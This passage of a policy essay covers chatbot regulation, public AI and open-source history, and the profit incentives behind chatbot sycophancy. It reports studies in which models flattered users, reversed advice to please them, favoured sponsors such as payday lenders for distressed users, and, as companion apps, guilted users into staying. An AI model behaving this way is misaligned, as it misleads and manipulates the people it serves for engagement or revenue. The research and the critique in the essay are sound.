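Some of the laws that states have passed are narrower. American legislatures considered about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors signed 16, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). California's earlier SB 243 requires companion chatbots to follow rules on disclosure and youth safety, and lets injured people sue, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains.

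Another approach is to write specific rules instead of requiring loyalty. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) propose a model law in *People-First Chatbot Bill*. It would treat chatbots as products, with liability for injuries, and forbid companies to use chat logs to target advertisements. It would also let users download their chats in a form that another service could read. Members of Congress introduced a federal bill based on the model in July, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that helped write it. A court could more easily establish whether a company had used chat logs for advertising than whether it had been loyal, but specific rules will miss tricks that nobody has thought of yet.

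### What the case depends on

Market discipline needs real competition. Switching chatbots does little good if the rivals have the same fault, and Lange argues that sycophancy arises wherever developers train models on human ratings, whatever their business model. Switching also becomes harder as a chatbot accumulates a user's history and preferences, or as the user grows attached to it. Without competition, a company can treat users worse and still keep them, so the law has to protect them. The right to move one's chats to another service would help. Open-weight models would also help by giving users another option, so defenders of corporate development have a reason to want them.

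Courts must be able to act and to impose costs that companies notice. As Tech Policy Press observes, courts offer remedies only after the harm. They also work poorly for small losses. Hardly anyone will sue over a few dollars lost on coffee beans, so a company can profit when a million customers each lose that much. For this reason, rather than rely on private lawsuits, Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to make companies report to the FTC harmful incidents involving consumer agents, including financial damage and actions the user never authorised.

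The case also depends on users noticing the harm, which is its most serious weakness. The parents of the woman with epilepsy could connect her death with a conversation, but the café owner who overpays for beans sees no sign that anything is wrong. She will not cancel, complain or sue, and the company's reputation will stay good. She has only the company's word that her assistant is working for her, so somebody else has to look inside the company. Lange wants reviewers with no commercial tie to it to examine its training data and monitoring and publish what they find.

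## The case for public and non-profit AI

Outside reviewers could tell the café owner whether a company was loyal to her, but the company would still have a financial reason to be disloyal. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, are prominent advocates of public AI who want users like her to have a chatbot from a developer without that incentive. Supporters of public AI care less about whether a developer publishes weights or issues tokens than about who funds and governs a system and who answers for its mistakes.

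*An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) gives an early definition of public AI as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. In *Policy 101*, Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir also include non-profit developers. Apertus and OLMo fit this wider definition, and the non-profit Current AI funds other such projects.

### A public option

In *Trust Issues* (2024), Schneier and Sanders observe that nobody would give important work to a human assistant they didn't trust. Schneier and Sanders don't trust the makers of the best-known models, because those companies choose the training data, the values and the permitted questions in secret and for their own benefit. Nor do they think publishing a model's weights is enough to earn trust, citing Meta, which released its Llama models but kept the training data to itself.

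A public developer has no shareholders to satisfy, and voters can remove the politicians in charge of it. In *How to build AI for democracy*, Schneier and Sanders consider this the main advantage over a company. They have less faith in non-profits, because building models takes so much money that corporate funders can gain influence over those non-profits. Their example is OpenAI, which began as a non-profit and then took billions of dollars from Microsoft.

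In *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) proposed a new US federal agency that would train general-purpose models and offer them to all American consumers at a reasonable price. They suggested an agency about the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and $1.65 billion a year. It would train its models on works in the public domain, material the government had licensed, and data citizens had agreed to share. It might run a basic chatbot but would leave specialised products to companies. The public would have a say in questions such as how to ration access when demand exceeded the available computers, or on what terms the police could use the models.

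They call this a public option, after the proposal for a government health plan that would compete with private insurers. Companies would still sell AI but would have to match the public model on price, quality and conduct, or lose customers. This could help the café owner even if she never used the public chatbot. If the public chatbot bought coffee beans without taking money from wholesalers, and enough people switched to it for that reason, her own provider might have to stop taking such payments too.

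But people will switch only to a chatbot that does the job nearly as well. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, admit that their example, Apertus, does not seriously compete with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It therefore puts little competitive pressure on companies so far.

The plan in that title is a rival proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders for the United States to take half the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which would give the public both a vote and a share of the profits. Nathan Sanders and Schneier like those aims, but they worry that a government whose wealth rose with the companies' value would have a reason to relax regulation, suppress competition and let the companies exploit their users. They cite Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. They think the money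 has held the government back on climate policy without making the companies greener. They would rather tax AI companies to share the wealth, and build public models to influence how AI behaves. Their reasoning also applies to holders of tradable tokens, whose wealth rises with the tokens' price.

### Why publishing a model is not enough

An essay in a collection from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that openness is useful for public AI but not enough on its own. Universities, start-ups and charities that want to build on published models still need to obtain chips, and open communities can also concentrate power in a few hands. The essay therefore recommends that governments attach conditions to their funding, such as open licences and public governance, and require audits by law. It also calls for much tougher competition enforcement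 so that public projects can compete fairly with large companies.

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives more practical reasons. Most open-source software runs on an ordinary computer, but a large model is no use until someone pays for the hardware to run it. Whoever runs it also collects users' questions and corrections, which can help to improve the next version. A company with a popular chatbot collects all this data itself, whereas the data from an open model is split among many hosts, which rarely share it with the developer.

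Tan and colleagues therefore want public money to pay for running and improving models as well as for training them. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit, already offers free access to models such as Apertus by pooling donated computing power from several countries. Several of Tan's co-authors work for organisations that could benefit from such funding.

### What happened to GNU/Linux

Some critics make a harsher charge, that open AI will enrich the very companies its supporters hope to restrain. One of their examples is GNU/Linux, a free operating system. It combines software from the programmer Richard Stallman's GNU project with Linux, the core program, or kernel, that controls a computer's hardware. In Internet Policy Review, Kostakis and Tympas tell its history as a warning, roughly as follows:

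1. In the 1990s, volunteers built free software in the hope that it would level the playing field.
2. Anyone could use it, so companies did, and the largest technology companies built their businesses on it.
3. Those companies became rich and powerful, while many of the volunteers earned nothing directly.
4. Openness therefore failed to spread power, and companies may take over open AI in the same way unless communities fund, own and govern it.

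Companies profited from free software. IT World Canada's *Amazon.com clicks with Linux* reports that Amazon told American regulators it had saved $17 million in the third quarter of 2001, about a quarter of its IT spending, mainly by moving to Linux. Some companies also used openness against their rivals. Sarah Myers West, who wrote a critique of "open" AI with David Gray Widder and Meredith Whittaker, gives two examples in an interview on the AI Now Institute's website. IBM invested a billion dollars in Linux because it feared Microsoft's dominance, and Google opened the code of Android, its phone system, hoping to compete with the iPhone.

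It is less clear that unpaid volunteers bore the cost. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) breaks down the 14,344 changes in a recent version of the Linux kernel by the developer's employer. Developers with no employer made 3.9% of them, and those whose employer Corbet could not identify made another 9.8%. Company staff made most of the rest, led by Intel and Google. The Linux Foundation's *The Top 10 Developers and Companies Contributing to the Linux Kernel* put the volunteers' share at 7.7% in 2015–16.

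The companies that gain from the kernel therefore now pay for most of the work on it. That doesn't settle whether the volunteers of the 1990s got a fair deal. Paying for the work also brings influence. Maintainers decide which changes to accept, and Meta's staff gave 11.8% of the approvals that maintainers added to other people's work, more than any other company's staff.

Kostakis and Tympas judge GNU/Linux by whether it levelled the playing field, but Stallman's aim was to give users control of their own computing. In *Who does that server really serve?* he lists four freedoms meant to provide that control, much like those in the Open Source Initiative's definition. None of them stops a company from getting rich. By Stallman's standard, everyone who runs GNU/Linux on their own machine has gained control that Microsoft's customers lack. One of his converts, writing in Fortune (2026), considers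 the system a success because it now powers most of the internet.

But most people use GNU/Linux on somebody else's machine. Stallman writes that free programs on a server "liberate the server operator, but not the server's users". Someone who pastes a letter into a translation website cannot see or change the program that translates it, even if the website's owner can. The café owner would be in the same position if she used an open-weight model through a host. Stallman thinks it would be good enough if she rented a server and chose the software on it, but few café owners will do that.

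Android shows how a company can publish code and keep control. Phone makers could copy and alter Android, but they needed Google's app store, and Google supplied it only if they installed its search app and browser. Other contracts stopped them from selling devices with versions of Android that Google had not approved, as PPC Land explains. The European Commission ruled against these restrictions in 2018, and the European Court of Justice upheld most of that decision on 2 July 2026, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2026). The remedy was competition law rather than public ownership. Google's power came from its app store, and an AI company could get similar power from its chips, its users' feedback or the office software that its customers already have.

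So openness did not redistribute power by itself, but users still gained something from it. The fair comparison is with a world that had only proprietary systems, where Amazon would probably have kept paying for the older Unix systems that Linux replaced. Its customers would have had no more control than they do now, and nobody would have had a free system to run at home.

Companies dominate downloads of open AI models less than they used to. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Companies accounted for 69% of downloads up to 2022 but only 37% in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%. Some of this shift may be superficial, because several of the most popular community accounts repackage companies' models to run more efficiently. Downloads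 also started to become more concentrated again in 2025, as the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen spread. The share of downloads for models with available training data fell from 79% to 40%.

Download counts also don't show who makes money from open work. Tan and colleagues, citing Widder, Whittaker and West, warn that the tests, tools and datasets volunteers create often benefit companies that keep their best models closed. Many volunteers now write open-source software with a company's coding agent, which gives the company a detailed record of how they work.

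### Slow projects and political control

Tan and colleagues argue for a public developer, even though companies offer good chatbots cheaply and many hosts run open models, because companies can withdraw what they offer. Alibaba did so in April 2026, when it ended free access to Qwen Code, its programming tool. Companies also don't have to publish the weights of their next models.

Governments could also regulate companies instead of competing with them. Tan and colleagues support regulation but point out that it does little to provide AI for people the market neglects. Researchers in Sweden, for example, built a model called GPT-SW3 because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish.

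Public projects can be very slow. Sanders, Schneier and Eisen acknowledge that the Webb space telescope took decades longer than planned and cost billions more, though they note that private projects fail too. Tan and colleagues cite GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope as public successes. These projects show that governments can build difficult things, but a language model that arrives even one year late will face much better competitors, while a telescope is still worth having if it arrives ten years late.

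Europe's record is mixed. National projects to build models for particular languages split computing power so finely that none had enough to compete with the leaders. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions, now has more than 10 million hours of chip time on European supercomputers, but it has mostly released small test models, whose quality Tan and colleagues call "unremarkable" beside Qwen or Kimi. The non-profit LAION did better with public supercomputers. People downloaded its audio model CLAP about 14 million times a month in early 2026, though it analyses sound and is not a chatbot.

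A government may also want things from a chatbot that users don't. China imposes its values on AI, and *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) cites reports of governments in Vietnam, Russia, Iran and elsewhere developing models to suit their political agendas. If the café owner asked such a chatbot whether a new business tax would hurt her, it might repeat the finance ministry's position.

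Private ownership does not prevent political interference either. When Elon Musk disagreed with answers his own model, Grok, gave on subjects such as left-wing violence, he publicly promised to "fix" them. Governments also influence commercial models through the text those models learn from. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) reports that Waight and colleagues found models rate governments more favourably when people ask in the national language of a country with tighter media control.

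Schneier and Sanders concede that public AI could be nationalistic, or even help a government oppress its citizens. They reply that people have more say over a democracy than over a company, especially where competition is weak, and that private models would still be available. This is a good defence of a public option, which people can refuse, but a weaker defence of the proposal in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) that public institutions should authorise the principles companies' models follow, because political pressure could then affect every model at once.

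Even a public option needs protection from the government that runs it. Sanders, Schneier and Eisen say that nobody should uproot such an important technology every four to eight years, and that institutions acting in good faith must run it, but they do not explain how to stop a new administration from rewriting the model. A government that regulates AI and runs a chatbot might also excuse its chatbot's faults, although it would have less at stake than if it owned half of OpenAI.

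Publishing the weights would limit the damage. Outsiders could compare each version with the last, and other hosts could keep offering the version from before an election. But people who stayed with the government's own service would still get whatever the new officials installed.

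## Does profit pull AI away from its users?

Chatbots treat users badly partly because companies pursue profit, so freedom from shareholders can solve only part of the problem. When a company has a reason to steer users towards a sponsor, its chatbot can do so without most of them noticing. But chatbots also flatter people when their makers earn nothing from it.

Economists call this kind of conflict a principal–agent problem. One person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose reward depends on something other than how well the principal does. A mechanic who earns money from repairs has a reason to find faults in a car that runs well, and the owner can't easily check the diagnosis because they rely on the mechanic to make it.

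With a chatbot, the user is the principal and the company is the agent, but the company is rewarded with revenue, which may not reflect how well it serves the user. The company has a similar problem with its model, because training rewards what the company can measure, and that may differ from what the company wants.

### Two answers for the café owner

Suppose the café owner asks an AI assistant about her plan before she signs the lease, and has not noticed the problem with the 900 cups. A candid assistant would do the sum and suggest that she try a market stall for a month, while a flattering one would call the plan brilliant and offer to help her choose an espresso machine. The figures below are invented averages for many users like her over the following year.

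| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| The user's loss | $500, on the stall | $30,000, on the café |
| Advertising revenue per user | $6 | $15 |
| Subscription revenue per user, at $20 a month | $192 | $120 to $240 |
| Users who give a thumbs-up | 55% | 85% |

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about her plan to open a café, and the plan is likely to fail. A candid answer is far better for her, but if advertisers fund the chatbot, the company earns more from a flattering one. If she goes ahead, advertisers will pay to reach her as she shops for machines, chairs and insurance, all of which she will have bought before the café fails.

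If users pay, the result depends on what they blame for their losses. Suppose a fifth of those who get the candid answer cancel at once in annoyance, and the rest stay all year. The company then collects an average of $192 per user. Suppose also that everyone who gets the flattering answer stays for six months, until the café fails. Those who blame the chatbot then cancel, having paid $120, and the others stay and pay $240 for the year. This average falls below $192 only if more than 40% blame the chatbot. A subscription company therefore earns more from honesty only when enough users trace their losses to the advice, and many might blame the rent or the weather instead.

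Training a model on thumbs-up ratings also favours the flattering answer, because users rate it on the day they read it, months before the café fails. A charity that gave its chatbot away, without earning revenue from it, would get the same flattery if it trained the model on the same ratings.

### The GPT-4o update

Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

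OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several scores for each answer, including scores for correctness, safety and whether users like it. For this update, it added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked helpful on its own, together weakened the main score that had been limiting sycophancy.

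The café example shows how an extra score can do that. A careful grader might give the candid answer 90 points out of 100 and the flattering answer 60, while users rate them 55 and 85. Both gaps are 30 points, so training would favour flattery once users' ratings counted for more than half of the total. OpenAI did not give the real weights in its explanation, so outsiders cannot check it.

Before release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to hold back future models that had behaviour problems, even when user trials went well.

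Profit's role in this is hard to judge. ChatGPT carried no advertisements in 2025, so advertisers can't have been the cause, but OpenAI had a commercial reason to want a model that people liked. A non-profit that trusted its users' ratings could have made the same mistake, and might have had fewer staff to notice it over a weekend.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing advertisements to Americans on 9 February 2026. By the end of August, the advertisements were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by late October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the service was available to advertisers in 89 countries.

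OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes the current rules. Advertisements still appear only on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. They are shown below answers, and OpenAI is also testing them in the space where users wait for an image to be generated. A system separate from the chat model chooses each advertisement based on its relevance to the conversation and the advertiser's bid. If a user has left personalisation on, the system can also use past chats. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but never see the chats, and they cannot change what ChatGPT says. OpenAI does not show advertisements to accounts it identifies as belonging to children, or in conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. People on the free plan can turn advertisements off if they accept fewer messages and tools.

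Under these rules, the café owner might see an advertisement for an espresso machine just below an answer that talks her out of buying one. The advertisement would do her little harm. The greater risk is that OpenAI's staff, who decide how the model talks, will gradually favour answers that lead to shopping. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised not to optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend on it, and to put users' trust ahead of revenue. But as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out, users cannot audit whether OpenAI has adjusted the answers to favour a product. There seems to be no public evidence that it has.

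OpenAI has already loosened its advertising rules slightly. In January it said it would keep advertisements away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health". By August it was accepting some health and finance advertisers and had changed its rules four times since March, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. The protected topic is now "personal health". This is the kind of change one would expect if revenue were influencing the rules.

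Other companies put advertisements closer to the answer. Google can place them within, above or below the AI summaries at the top of its search results, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

Advertising also pays for a service that some people would otherwise not have. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models the economics of a company that sells both subscriptions and advertisements. In the model, commercial influence can make answers less useful, for example when a product comparison favours a sponsor whose product suits the user less well. But advertising revenue can also make it profitable to offer a good chatbot to people who would get nothing useful if the company relied on subscriptions alone. A legal limit on advertisements reduces both the commercial influence and the revenue. Someone who cannot afford a subscription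 may be better off with a strong chatbot that carries advertisements than with a weak one without them.

### Chatbots with sponsors to favour

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) tested what happens when a company lets sponsors influence an AI's answers, which OpenAI's rules forbid. The study used twelve models as booking assistants on a travel website, with standing instructions that mentioned the site's sponsors. When a user asked for help getting to Mumbai, the model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored flight on a similar schedule for $500 to $700.

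The ten open-weight models recommended the expensive flight in 47% of trials on average, compared with 53% for two older OpenAI models. Individual models ranged from 17% to 81%. When the user in another test explicitly asked to book the cheaper flight, the open-weight models still brought up the sponsored one in 42% of trials, and in most of those they did not make the sponsorship clear. Publishing the weights did not protect users here, because whoever runs a chatbot writes its instructions.

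The worst results came when the instructions told the models to promote payday lenders and the user described being in financial trouble. A simple program counted promotion in all 200 trials of the OpenAI models and in 958 of 1,000 trials of the open-weight models. It counted every reply that mentioned the lenders or payday loans, so it would also have counted a warning against them. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and estimated this error rate at below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish a rate that low.

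The percentages for the flights are also rough. Maier and colleagues were repeating a study by Wu and colleagues, which had found that most of 23 leading models recommended the sponsored flight. Maier's team expected a rate of about 65%, but their first attempt gave 4.7%. This was because they had set the output limit too low for the model that graded the replies, and it was running out of space before it gave a verdict.

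Users could defend themselves quite easily by first asking for a neutral table comparing the options. The open-weight models then recommended the sponsored flight in only 1% of trials, and the OpenAI models in none. But people are unlikely to ask for such a table unless they already suspect something is wrong, and most don't. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 regular ebook readers each chose a book to receive. The researchers had picked a fifth of the catalogue at random to be "sponsored" and promoted those books in five different ways.

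| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

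The detection score measures what share of the books readers named as promoted were actually sponsored. Readers who noticed nothing scored zero. The chatbot ran on five leading models in turn, including versions of GPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and there was no significant difference among them.

People chose sponsored books about as often when a chatbot listed them first as when they used a search engine, and the small difference could be due to chance. When the chatbot tried to persuade people to choose those books, the rate nearly tripled, and labelling them as sponsored did not significantly reduce it. OpenAI's promise to keep advertisers out of the answer is therefore much more valuable to users than its promise to label advertisements. If it kept only the second promise, people would still be easy to steer.

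Readers who chose a sponsored book may not have lost much, because the researchers picked those books at random and they were presumably as good as the rest. When offered a dollar for their book, people who had used a persuasive chatbot kept it about as often as everyone else. About 5 percentage points fewer kept it once they learned that the chatbot had tried to persuade them. Users lose more when the sponsored product is worse value, as the flights to Mumbai were.

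### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and their makers usually gain when people talk to it for longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how chatbots on six popular apps responded to 1,200 farewells. In more than a third of cases, the chatbot used a tactic that might keep the user talking, such as making them feel guilty about leaving or hinting at something they would miss.

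In experiments with 3,300 American adults, people sent up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye when the chatbot used one of these tactics. They stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. This is a clearer case of a conflict of interest than the GPT-4o update, because the user has just said they want to leave and the chatbot tries to keep them talking.

Even so, profit doesn't make such behaviour inevitable. One of the six apps, a wellness app called Flourish, used none of the tactics. The manipulation also made people more inclined to give up the app, so a company that wants to keep its subscribers has a reason to avoid it. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell why the chatbots used the tactics. A company might have instructed its chatbot to use them, or it might have trained the model to prolong conversations without looking closely at how the model did so.

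### Companies that changed course

In the ordinary chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than its predecessor, ChatGPT-4o, and reinforced delusions less, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026). The study covered 56 conversations of 20 turns each with the two models, testing whether they would encourage delusions and conspiracy theories. Two research assistants and a language model graded every conversation. OpenAI still wanted its users' money when its models improved, which suggests that profit alone does not determine how a chatbot behaves.

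OpenAI sold subscriptions throughout, so its policy must have changed either because flattery had become bad for business or for some reason other than profit. The lawsuits and the embarrassment over GPT-4o may have contributed. Some customers who had come to depend on GPT-4o protested when OpenAI later withdrew it.

The audit was small and covered one company. Kirgis and colleagues also found substantial levels of harmful behaviour in the newer model. Their results differed greatly between the chat interface and the API. Software developers use the API to connect to the model, and researchers run nearly all their tests through it. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated a test through the same API two months later, the result reversed. A sycophancy score may therefore be a poor guide to how the model responds to ordinary users, or to how it will respond a month later.

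Scores also depend on what the tester means by sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of whether models abandon correct facts when users object, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a test of how models respond to people seeking personal advice. GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT. In the paper's survey of 106 experts, 94% agreed that sycophancy was a significant problem, but the experts disagreed about which behaviours counted. Most recognised open flattery, but they were divided over criticism softened to spare someone's feelings.

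Anthropic went further than OpenAI in February 2026, when it pledged that Claude would carry no advertisements and that advertisers would not influence its answers. Anthropic earns its money from businesses and subscribers, so the pledge costs it less than it would cost a company with a billion users on a free plan, and Anthropic could reverse it. But the pledge shows that a company can see a commercial advantage in refusing advertisers' money. It does not remove the other incentive in the café example, which is that subscribers stay longer with a chatbot that flatters them.

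### Customers who prefer flattery

Profit gives companies a strong incentive to build sycophantic models, because people like such models. Writing in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with about 2,400 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. After a single conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

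The same participants trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. A company that follows its customers' preferences therefore has a reason to keep the flattery, and its customers won't complain. The other person in the conflict is also harmed but has no say.

These results weaken the argument that competition will protect users, because users may switch to the chatbot that flatters them. They also give little reason to expect better from a developer that answers to its users. If the members of a cooperative voted for the model they liked best, they might well choose the one that told them they were right. To avoid this, any developer would have to give weight to something other than its users' immediate approval, at the risk of meddling in their choices.

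### Where flattery enters training

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that much of AI models' sycophancy appears before they are trained on human feedback. The usual explanation is that people reward it when they rate answers or choose between them, as in the GPT-4o update. Both studies used models whose developers had published checkpoints, which are copies saved after each stage of training, so the researchers could see when the behaviour appeared.

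In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small models after each stage of training. After pretraining, the models responded sycophantically to 41–53% of the requests for personal advice in ELEPHANT. After fine-tuning on worked examples, the rate was 75–84%. Training on people's preferences then changed the rate by at most about four points, up or down. Across three tests and three models, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine cases.

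One reason may be the amount of data, as there were 7 to 43 times as many worked examples as preference examples. Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of activity inside each model that goes with sycophancy, and measured how strongly each training dataset produced it. For all three models, the four datasets that produced it most strongly were collections of worked examples.

This shifts some of the responsibility from users, who give the ratings, to developers, who choose the examples. Yang and colleagues note that developers tend to gain when sycophantic models keep people engaged, so a commercial motive could still play a part. However, two of the three models came from Ai2, the non-profit behind OLMo, and were sycophantic even though Ai2 had no advertisers.

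Ai2 may have inherited some of this flattery from companies. Other developers' leading models had written a sizeable portion of the worked examples, and those models had already had preference training. A non-profit that uses distillation to save money can therefore pick up flattery that a company's customers rewarded. Yang and colleagues could not trace the influence further back because the companies keep their training methods secret.

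Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. They gave 13 checkpoints from five model families multiple-choice questions, sometimes preceded by a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Models that had only been through pretraining already leaned towards the claimed answer, and leaned further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was usually wrong. Models plausibly learn this from ordinary text, in which professors are right more often.

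The other behaviour is giving in when a user objects. After a model answered correctly, the researchers replied that they didn't think that was right, but gave no reason. Pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model gave in more often than the pretrained model it came from. In the one family where the researchers could compare all the stages with the pretrained model, training on worked examples had the largest effect.

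Yang and colleagues found, by contrast, that pretrained models often abandoned correct answers. The researchers' objections grew more forceful and included justifications and citations, which may explain the difference. In both studies, though, models became more sycophantic in important ways before any preference training. Both studies used small models, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

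Yao and colleagues also replied to models' correct answers by naming a wrong one. On the questions where each model had been most certain, OLMo 2, from the non-profit Ai2, switched to the wrong answer every time, and models from two companies, Meta and Mistral, switched nearly every time. Tülu 3, also from Ai2, switched on between a third and three quarters of the questions, depending on the stage of training. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 switched least often, on only about a quarter.

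## Do open models treat their users better?

In most direct comparisons, the best closed models have flattered people less and protected them better than the open-weight models have. But the open models in these tests were usually smaller, older or weaker, so the results don't show how much of the gap is due to openness.

Publishing a model's weights does not change its answers. Openness can affect users only through the choices a developer makes before release, the instructions and filters a host adds, or the changes people make to the released model. Most of the tests use models as their developers released them, so they mainly compare developers.

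### Advice that changes to please

The largest comparison comes from Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*. They tested whether 17 models would reverse their advice to match what a user wanted to hear:

1. They asked a model 30 times whether something was good or bad, without giving an opinion. Each reply had to begin with a verdict.
2. They kept the topic for that model only if at least 80% of the replies agreed.
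3. In a new conversation, they stated the opposite preference, gave no argument for it, and asked the same question another 30 times.
4. They counted how many replies switched to the user's side.

Suppose 27 of a model's 30 replies describe borrowing from relatives to start a business as bad. The café owner then tells the model she is considering it. If 12 of the next 30 replies describe it as good, the model's reversal rate on that topic is 40%.

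Jiang and colleagues used 600 topics from areas such as health habits, personal finance and relationships, and collected 290,460 replies in the second round. Among the open-weight models, the reversal rates were 40% for Mistral's models, 35% for Alibaba's Qwen and 30% for Google's Gemma. The closed models did much better, at 12% for OpenAI's GPT and 11% for Google's Gemini. Seven of the nine open models exceeded 17.5%, and none of the closed models did.

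Some reversals may have been reasonable. Jiang and colleagues count every one as sycophancy because the user offers no new information, but a preference can be informative. Someone who says they like studying in a group has given a reason to think it would suit them. Models reversed most often on education, at 39%, and least often on the environment, at 7%, where a person's tastes matter less.

People would struggle to notice these reversals from a single reply. Jiang and colleagues asked two other language models to judge whether each reply was sycophantic, and on average the judges were barely more accurate than guessing. Programs trained for the task did somewhat better but could hardly detect reversals by GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model. Detection was harder in this test than it would be in an ordinary chat, because the instructions forbade the models writing the replies from mentioning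 the user's preference.

### Small, old models against newer ones

The nine open models that Jiang and colleagues tested each had at most 27 billion weights, and most dated from 2023 or 2024. The closed group included several models from 2026. Nobody looking for the best open model in December 2026 would choose any of those nine.

More capable models also reversed less often, judging by the 12 models for which Jiang and colleagues had scores from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The most capable models in the study were mostly closed, so this doesn't settle whether capability or openness was responsible.

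Reversal rates differ widely among open models. Among Mistral's three, the rate fell from 56% for the smallest, with 7 billion weights, to 47% for the next and 16% for the largest, with 24 billion. All three have published weights, so openness cannot explain the difference. The rate did not fall steadily with size among Google's Gemma models. The smallest reversed in 52% of replies and the middle one, Gemma-2-9B, in only 8.1%, which is better than the average for either closed family. Gemma's average implies a rate of about 30% for the largest, so size does not fully explain the differences either.

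Age doesn't explain the difference either. GPT-4o mini came out in 2024, around the same time as Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, and it stayed below the 17.5% limit like the other closed models. OpenAI has never published the model's size, so it may have been larger than its open competitors.

The number of replies also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Nearly 300,000 replies give a precise rate for each model, but the models come from only five families, two of them made by Google. If openness had no effect, the two closed families would still have a one in ten chance of ranking in the top two places.

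### Moral judgements about pictures

Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, found a similar gap in models that can interpret images. They showed 13 models a picture and asked whether the behaviour in it was morally wrong. Then they disagreed with the answer without giving evidence, and asked again. On 1,264 real photographs, the eight open models changed their answers 34% of the time on average, against 7% for the five closed ones. On 600 synthetic images, the averages were 43% and 16%.

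Some of the open models' reversals were probably malfunctions. After the researchers disagreed with it, Qwen2-VL-2B, a very small model, called all the synthetic images and nearly all the photographs morally wrong. It had stopped judging the pictures, so its high reversal rate is poor evidence of sycophancy.

Alibaba offers a more useful comparison because it makes both kinds of model. Its open Qwen3-VL-32B changed its answer on 11% of the photographs and 20% of the synthetic images, compared with 18% and 48% for its closed Qwen-VL-Max. The open model was clearly steadier in this test, though the two may differ in age and design. But InternVL3.5-38B, the largest open model in the study, changed its answer on 66% of the photographs, the worst rate of all 13 models.

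Changing an answer is sometimes the right response. On the synthetic images, several models became more accurate after the researchers disagreed with them, because their first answers had often been wrong. A model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on this measure, but users couldn't correct its mistakes.

The instructions given to a model can matter more than who made it. Rabby and colleagues told models to reason step by step and base their judgement on what was visible in the picture. In the best case, this cut the reversal rate on the photographs from 27% to under 1%. A host could add such instructions to an open or closed model without retraining it.

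### People in distress

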